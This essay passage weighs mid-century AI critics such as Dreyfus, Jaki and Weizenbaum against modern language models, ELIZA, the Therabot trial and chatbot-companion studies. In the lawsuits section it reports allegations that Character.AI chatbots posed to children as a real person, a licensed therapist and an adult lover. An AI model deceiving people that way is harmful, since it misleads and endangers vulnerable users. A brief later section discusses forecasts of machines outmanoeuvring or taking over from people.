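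In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019), Emily Reif and colleagues at Google plotted the numbers that the language model BERT produced for "die" in many sentences. The numbers fell into distinct clusters for different senses of the word, including the German article, the verb and the object that people throw in games.

In a sense the model still follows rules, since everything it does is arithmetic, but the rules are about numbers rather than horses or saddles. Jaki was right that only the context can settle what "bit" means. He joked about the "fun" that such words would give ambitious programmers. Programmers made much better progress once they stopped trying to write the contexts down. Jaki would still have denied that the model understands "bit", because he argued from universals that no machine can know even one word.

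### Papert's reply and the chess game

Dreyfus's colleagues at MIT did not take his criticisms well. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert (1968) accused him of getting nearly all his facts wrong and of rationalising a common prejudice. Papert wrote that his own maiden Aunt Agatha held the same opinions and gave more honest reasons for them.

In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and he emphasized a ten-year-old's victory over one. In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play Mac Hack, a new program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and it beat him soundly. A computing newsletter printed the game with Dreyfus's sentence as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not predicting anything.

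That was true, and one amateur's defeat refutes very little. Papert's other objections are more serious. He noticed that Dreyfus kept treating the failure of one method as proof that no method could work. He also thought Dreyfus held machines to a superhuman standard, since people betting on horses also overlook facts like a horse's allergy to goldenrod.

Above all, Papert accused Dreyfus of ignoring quantity. Dreyfus classed checkers as programmable and chess as doubtful. Papert answered that the difference is one of degree, with perhaps 7 legal moves in a typical checkers position and 30 in a typical chess position. Looking six moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, would therefore mean examining about 118,000 sequences in checkers and 729 million in chess. That was far too many for the computers of 1968, but not impossible in principle. Papert wrote that Dreyfus's theory had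 "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'", and that he was judging all possible computers by the "puny machines" of the first decade.

Papert was right about size but too optimistic about his own side's prospects. He insisted that AI was not stagnating, yet hand-written programs never came near ordinary common sense. The most determined attempt was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984. Its staff spent decades entering millions of everyday facts and rules but did not produce a machine that could hold a normal conversation. *Perceptrons* (1969), Papert's book with Marvin Minsky on the limits of simple neural networks, helped turn researchers away from the approach that eventually succeeded.

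### Chess and translation since then

Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could examine about 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus had not considered counting out on that scale, and Deep Blue's success showed that a computer didn't need to zero in as people do. Later programs came closer to zeroing in. For *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a neural network on ten million games that a conventional chess engine had evaluated. The network chose its moves without working through sequences of replies, and it reached a grandmaster-level rating in fast online games against people. Its training depended on the engine's counting out, but when it played, it relied on the kind of quick assessment that Dreyfus thought digital computers could not make.

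By Dreyfus's account, five American government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation by the mid-1960s, and a critical official report in 1966 ended most of the funding. Jaki used this as evidence in 1972, writing that after two decades and millions of dollars, machine translation "has now been largely shelved", although it was only the most elementary part of reducing language to quantities.

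Work on machine translation (MT) resumed, and from about 1990 researchers increasingly replaced grammatical rules with statistics from texts that people had already translated. Neural networks replaced these methods in the 2010s, and large language models (LLMs) now lead the field. Tom Kocmi and colleagues, who run the field's main annual competition, subtitled their 2024 report "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet". In 2025 they chose harder texts and subtitled their report "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". Professional annotators still find mistakes. But Bar-Hillel had said that no "existing or imaginable program" could work out which pen held the box, and programs now do this easily. His sentence is no longer much of a test, since it is famous enough to appear often in the training data.

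Jaki had prepared for this outcome. Even in 1972 he asked what a dualist should do if attempts to reduce language and psychology to quantities succeeded, and he answered that machines would still not even add. But he spent much more of the article on their failures. By 1988 his emphasis had changed. He still enjoyed listing hard cases, including the comma that separates "God save the Queen" from "God, save the Queen", but he called arguing from them a temptation and made resisting it the first of his ten guidelines for critics of AI.

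The advice was sound, and it kept his main argument from failing as the translation example did. It also meant that nothing a machine did could count against him. Dreyfus made riskier claims and was wrong more often, but we can learn from his mistakes.

### Why Jaki rejected Dreyfus

Like Dreyfus, Jaki thought that language was more than a set of rules, but he objected to Dreyfus's philosophy, phenomenology, which starts from careful description of experience. Jaki thought it kept people from asking what the mind really is, and he approvingly quoted the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum, who had called Dreyfus's philosophy a "ball of fluff" and "cotton candy".

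One of Jaki's two specific complaints was that Dreyfus "falsifies Aristotle by turning him into a forerunner of Descartes". This doesn't fit the 1972 edition of *What Computers Can't Do*, where Dreyfus presents Aristotle as an opponent of Plato's demand for explicit rules and cites his view that only perception can settle how far a man may go wrong before he deserves blame. Jaki was citing the 1979 edition and *Mind over Machine* (1986), which Dreyfus wrote with his brother Stuart, so the charge may fit those better.

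Jaki's other complaint was that Dreyfus had escaped the materialism of AI only by adopting "a covert materialism" of his own. Jaki agreed that human thinking always involves the body, but denied that this makes understanding a bodily process, however complicated. He was right about Dreyfus's position, but Dreyfus did not hide it. Dreyfus wrote in 1972 that he saw no reason in principle why people could not build an artificial agent with a body, if its parts were sufficiently like ours. In 1965 he had already looked forward to non-digital machines that might deal with everyday life. He also left open whether a "child computer" could start with fixed responses and become intelligent by learning, though he doubted it.

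Dreyfus thought that engineers were building the wrong kind of machine, but Jaki put the chances of intelligent machines at "absolutely nil" and would not have made an exception for a brain-like computer with a body.

### Networks without bodies

Trained neural networks support Dreyfus's attack on hand-written rules. They deal with ambiguity and context much better than symbolic AI did, without anyone listing the relevant facts. But they run on ordinary digital chips, so Dreyfus was wrong when he said in 1965 that real progress with everyday language would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort".

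Hubert Dreyfus recognised the importance of neural networks fairly early. In "Making a Mind Versus Modeling a Brain" (1988), he and his brother Stuart welcomed them as a sign that intelligent behaviour might not require a theory of the world. But they worried that a network learning from examples might not generalise as people do, because it might pick out different similarities. In 1992 the brothers told a story, possibly apocryphal, about a network that the army had trained to spot tanks among trees. It had instead learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, because the photographs with and without tanks had been taken on different days. They thought a network could share our sense of similarity only if it had human needs and emotions and a body much like ours.

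Language models are strong evidence against Dreyfus's claim that human-like understanding requires a body. They have no bodies, yet they generalise enough like people to translate a novel or follow a joke. Dreyfus's defenders can reasonably reply that the models learned from text written by people with bodies, but this changes the claim. If a machine can learn what it needs from our descriptions of embodied life, it does not need a body of its own.

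Models trained largely on text can now operate bodies. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, November 2026). The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind announced a model built for robots and reported that, in a proof of concept, a humanoid running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success.

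The factory result is impressive, but a production line is very different from everyday life. Engineers usually decide in advance which objects matter and where they will be, which is the part Dreyfus thought machines could not do. The simulated tests are more informative about his claim because the language models were not built to control robots. The tests show that a model can apply some of what it has learned to controlling a robot, though it failed 39% of the time.

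In 1972 Dreyfus doubted that a digital computer could finish its calculations before a ping-pong ball arrived. Papert had already called this a routine engineering problem, and by 2024 a Google DeepMind robot could beat beginners at table tennis, though it lost every time to advanced players. Physical skill has still come more slowly than almost anyone in the 1960s expected. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the same month that GPT-6.2 Astra was failing more than a third of its episodes with a simulated body. Dreyfus argued that everyday activity is more primitive than mathematics, and that researchers were wrong to treat it as the next level of complexity. This argument has held up much better than his view that digital computers could not manage everyday activity.

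## Should computers be kept from some human decisions?

Dreyfus and Weizenbaum both thought that human understanding grows out of living a human life. Dreyfus stressed having a body and concluded that digital computers would fail at everyday tasks. Weizenbaum stressed experience, such as growing up in a family, and concluded that it would be wrong to hand some decisions to a computer even if it could make them. He began to think this after watching people talk to ELIZA.

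### ELIZA

In a 1966 article, Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that could keep up a typed conversation in English. Its best-known script imitated a therapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to talk by reflecting their words back to them. The role suited a simple program because a therapist can ask about anything without seeming ignorant.

In *Computers and the Nature of Man*, Grabiner (1986) reprints parts of a sample conversation with ELIZA. A woman typed that men were all alike, and ELIZA asked in what way. She said they were always bugging people, and it asked for an example. She replied that her boyfriend had made her come there. Later, when the program asked what else she associated with her father, she typed only "bullies". ELIZA then asked whether that had anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there.

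The program produced its replies like this:

1. It searched each sentence for keywords. "Always" triggered a request for an example, and "mother" a request to hear more about the family.
2. It compared the sentence with a template for that keyword. In "It seems that you hate me", one template picked out whatever stood between "you" and "me".
3. It put those words into a stock reply, giving "What makes you think I hate you". Similar substitutions turned "my" into "your".
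4. It stored some of the statements that contained "my". When a later sentence had no keyword, it could bring one of them back and ask whether there was a connection.

The program asked about the boyfriend because it found no keyword in the woman's last reply, although the question looks like an insight into her troubles with men.

In his book, Weizenbaum recalled three reactions to ELIZA that alarmed him. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues suggested that a computer could treat several hundred patients an hour. Other people believed that ELIZA had solved the general problem of how computers could understand language. According to Grabiner, Weizenbaum was shocked because he took these reactions to mean that people already thought of themselves as complicated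 machines.

Jaki took ELIZA less seriously than Weizenbaum did. In 1988 he advised critics of AI to quote Margaret Boden, a philosopher sympathetic to the field, who thought "fraud" was a fair description of the program. Weizenbaum knew that ELIZA was a trick, but he worried about how well it worked, and that worry has persisted as programs have improved. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* reports that in 2023 OpenAI's head of safety posted about a "quite emotional, personal conversation" with ChatGPT.

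### Ability and duty

In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum made one claim about what computers can do and another about what people should let them do. The two claims are easy to confuse because he supported both by pointing to what machines lack.

Weizenbaum set no upper limit to how intelligent a computmight become. He argued that its intelligence would still be alien to some human concerns, because people acquire their intelligence by growing up among other people. For example, he doubted that a computer could ever understand the longing for love behind a shy young man's invitation to dinner.

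A language model today can easily explain what the young man hopes for and why he is nervous. Weizenbaum could rightly reply that describing a longing is different from having felt one, but this makes his claim about what computers can do much weaker, since the difference might never show in anything the machine does.

Weizenbaum also distinguished calculation from judgement. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* describes this as the difference between deciding, which can be programmed, and choosing, which requires judgement and can take account of emotions. A program could work out a prison sentence from the offence and the defendant's record, but a judge also has to consider whether something else about the case, such as a dying parent, should matter. Berry (2024), in *Judging Computation*, quotes Weizenbaum's view that a computer's verdict would be "nothing more than a determined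 calculation" with only one possible outcome. But having only one possible outcome can't be what matters, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random and this doesn't improve their judgement.

Weizenbaum accepted that computers could make judicial and psychiatric decisions, and might get some of them right. He thought they ought not to make them, because they would reach their answers "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". His second, more cautious reason was that nobody yet knew how to make a computer wise, so for now we should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom. Even if someone did build a wise computer, his first reason would still apply.

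The argument is strongest for judges. A defendant has a right to reasons, and to a person who must answer for them. Weizenbaum devoted a chapter to working programs that even their programmers don't fully understand, and language models are a more extreme case. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled in *State v. Loomis* that judges may consult a commercial program's estimate of whether an offender will reoffend, but may not let it determine the sentence. But this argument is about accountability rather than human experience. It applies equally to a human judge who gives no reasons, and it would be weaker if people could inspect a computer's reasons and appeal against them.

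### McCarthy's review

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, reviewed Weizenbaum's book in 1976 under the title "An Unreasonable Book". He called it moralistic and incoherent, and attributed much of it to "new left" politics. He agreed that computers should not do things that nobody should do, but he saw nothing immoral in using a program to treat psychiatric patients if it could cure them. He compared Weizenbaum's objection to the old religious objections to dissecting corpses. He wrote that even the popes had come to accept that doctors could treat the body as a machine and still regard it as the temple of the soul.

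In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) complained that McCarthy had misread him. McCarthy had listed as the first main point of Weizenbaum's book that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as people, but Weizenbaum quoted the page where he had said he saw no way to set such a limit. He answered McCarthy on therapy by saying that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what was lost in the process. He wrote that a surgeon has to treat the patient as an object while cutting, but that nobody should lead patients to see themselves as objects, which he feared therapy by computer would necessarily do.

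In September, Weizenbaum (1976) was still complaining that McCarthy seemed unwilling to correct the review. In a shorter version the following January, McCarthy acknowledged that Weizenbaum set no limit on the problems computers could solve, except those that required understanding people. The physicist Greenberger (1977), in *Book-review complaint*, objected that having McCarthy review the book at all was "a clear case of letting the wolf tend the sheep", because the book criticises McCarthy's own work.

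The comparison with lobotomy doesn't answer McCarthy. Lobotomy left many patients apathetic or disabled, and anyone weighing harms and benefits would count that against it. If therapy by computer damages people's view of themselves, that is also a harm researchers can look for, though Weizenbaum had no evidence of it. But McCarthy wrote as if "cure" needed no explanation, and Weizenbaum was right that a treatment can remove symptoms and still leave the patient worse off.

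### Jaki on dignity and on Weizenbaum

Jaki also feared for human dignity, but he blamed the habit of reducing values to patterns of behaviour. In 1972 he complained that schools and colleges had taught a generation that ethical values are merely patterns, so that anything became acceptable once enough people did it. By 1988 he thought enthusiasm for AI was making this worse by encouraging people to respect only what they could quantify.

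Jaki's remedy was a return to dualism, which he called "the only road toward social health", and ultimately to Christianity. He denied that anyone could secure the individual's unconditional dignity on secular grounds. Weizenbaum, who came from a Jewish family that left Germany in 1936, agreed that science gives an impoverished view of life when people treat it as the only legitimate one, but he said the same of religion.

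Weizenbaum's book shows that people can defend human dignity without appealing to religion. Jaki would probably have answered that such people rely on inherited Christian values without noticing, as he suggested of Winston Churchill. Even if he was right about the history, his remedy doesn't help a court or a hospital decide which tasks to keep from a machine. He warned in 1988 that people might abuse computers, as they had abused other inventions, but he did not name any job that computers should not do.

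In a footnote to the same essay, Jaki dismissed Weizenbaum as one of the critics left with "lame alternatives" because creativity and wisdom were all they denied to machines. He cited Weizenbaum's sentence about alien intelligence as his example.

Jaki's objection mostly does not apply to Weizenbaum, who had already granted that a computer's intelligence might have no limit. Weizenbaum mainly wanted to limit what people hand over to computers, and that limit would still hold for a more capable machine. The objection is stronger against his claim that the machine must remain alien. If a computer can understand "bridge" and "Tuesday", Weizenbaum has to explain why it could not understand "grief". He could say that some words make full sense only to people who have lived through what they describe. That is at least a principled limit, though language models have made it harder to defend.

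### If machines understood one word

Jaki's all-or-nothing view of understanding also led him, in a way, to take predictions of a machine takeover seriously. In 1970, Minsky forecast machines of incalculable power and added that people would then survive "at their sufferance". If people were lucky, he said, the machines might keep them as pets. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, had predicted in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would design even better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. Jaki quoted a later article in which Good imagined converting the world's population into a single ultraintelligent being.

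Jaki accepted that if machines understood anything at all, human minds could hardly control them. But he held that machines understand nothing, so he concluded that there was no takeover to fear.

That doesn't follow, because the forecasts, as Jaki read them, are about machines that understand. They don't cover what machines might do without understanding. Mac Hack beat Dreyfus at chess although, in Jaki's view, it understood nothing about the game. A program might outmanoeuvre people in business or war in the same way. Jaki expected formalization to advance rapidly, so he had little reason to think that machines without understanding would remain harmless.

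Weizenbaum mainly feared that people would voluntarily hand their "inherently human problems" over to computers, as Berry reports.

### Therapists and companions

In the 1970s McCarthy thought it pointless to debate whether programs should do psychiatry when none could. Some now can to a degree, including Therabot, a language model trained on therapy conversations written by experts. Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested it in "Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment" (2025). Their 210 adult participants had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 used Therabot and 104 stayed on a waiting list.

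On a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, depressed participants improved by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points without it. Four weeks later, the improvements had grown to 7.9 and 4.2 points. Participants used the chatbot for more than six hours on average, and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients in other studies had rated theirs with human therapists.

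This is good evidence about ability. Weizenbaum wrote in 1976 that he could not see how such a system could cure people "in any reasonable sense", and a large reduction in depression seems to be at least part of a cure. The trial doesn't show that Therabot is as good as a human therapist, because the comparison group received no treatment from the researchers. Staff also monitored the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies.

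The trial is only indirect evidence on whether computers ought to provide therapy. Withholding a treatment that works harms people, especially those who cannot get a therapist, and Weizenbaum gave this harm little weight. But nobody measured whether the participants came to see themselves as objects, which was what he feared.

Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI looked for a different harm, emotional reliance, in "How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use" (2025). They had 981 adults use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, randomly assigning each to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialised less.

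That finding may not support Weizenbaum, because the participants decided how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked more. The differences between the randomly assigned groups were small and mixed. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could choose their own, but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. Every group used ChatGPT, so the study cannot show whether people would have been better off without it.

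The lawsuits against Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, concern children who talked to chatbots without a clinician's supervision. Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself at 14 after months of conversations with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. She alleged that the company's chatbots had posed as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover. The parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who also killed herself, sued in September 2025. The company barred under-18s from open-ended chats that November, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle with several families, including Garcia's.

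Because of the settlement, no court ruled on whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death. The lawsuits also provide little evidence about whether a machine can do therapy, since Character.AI was selling entertainment. They do concern duty, but the families' argument did not depend on Weizenbaum's premise that machine intelligence is alien. They accused a company of failing to protect children from a dangerous product, and McCarthy's approach of weighing harms against benefits would cover that complaint.

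But McCarthy was wrong to think that the moral question could wait until programs were able to do psychiatry. People began confiding in ELIZA when it could do little more than rearrange their sentences.
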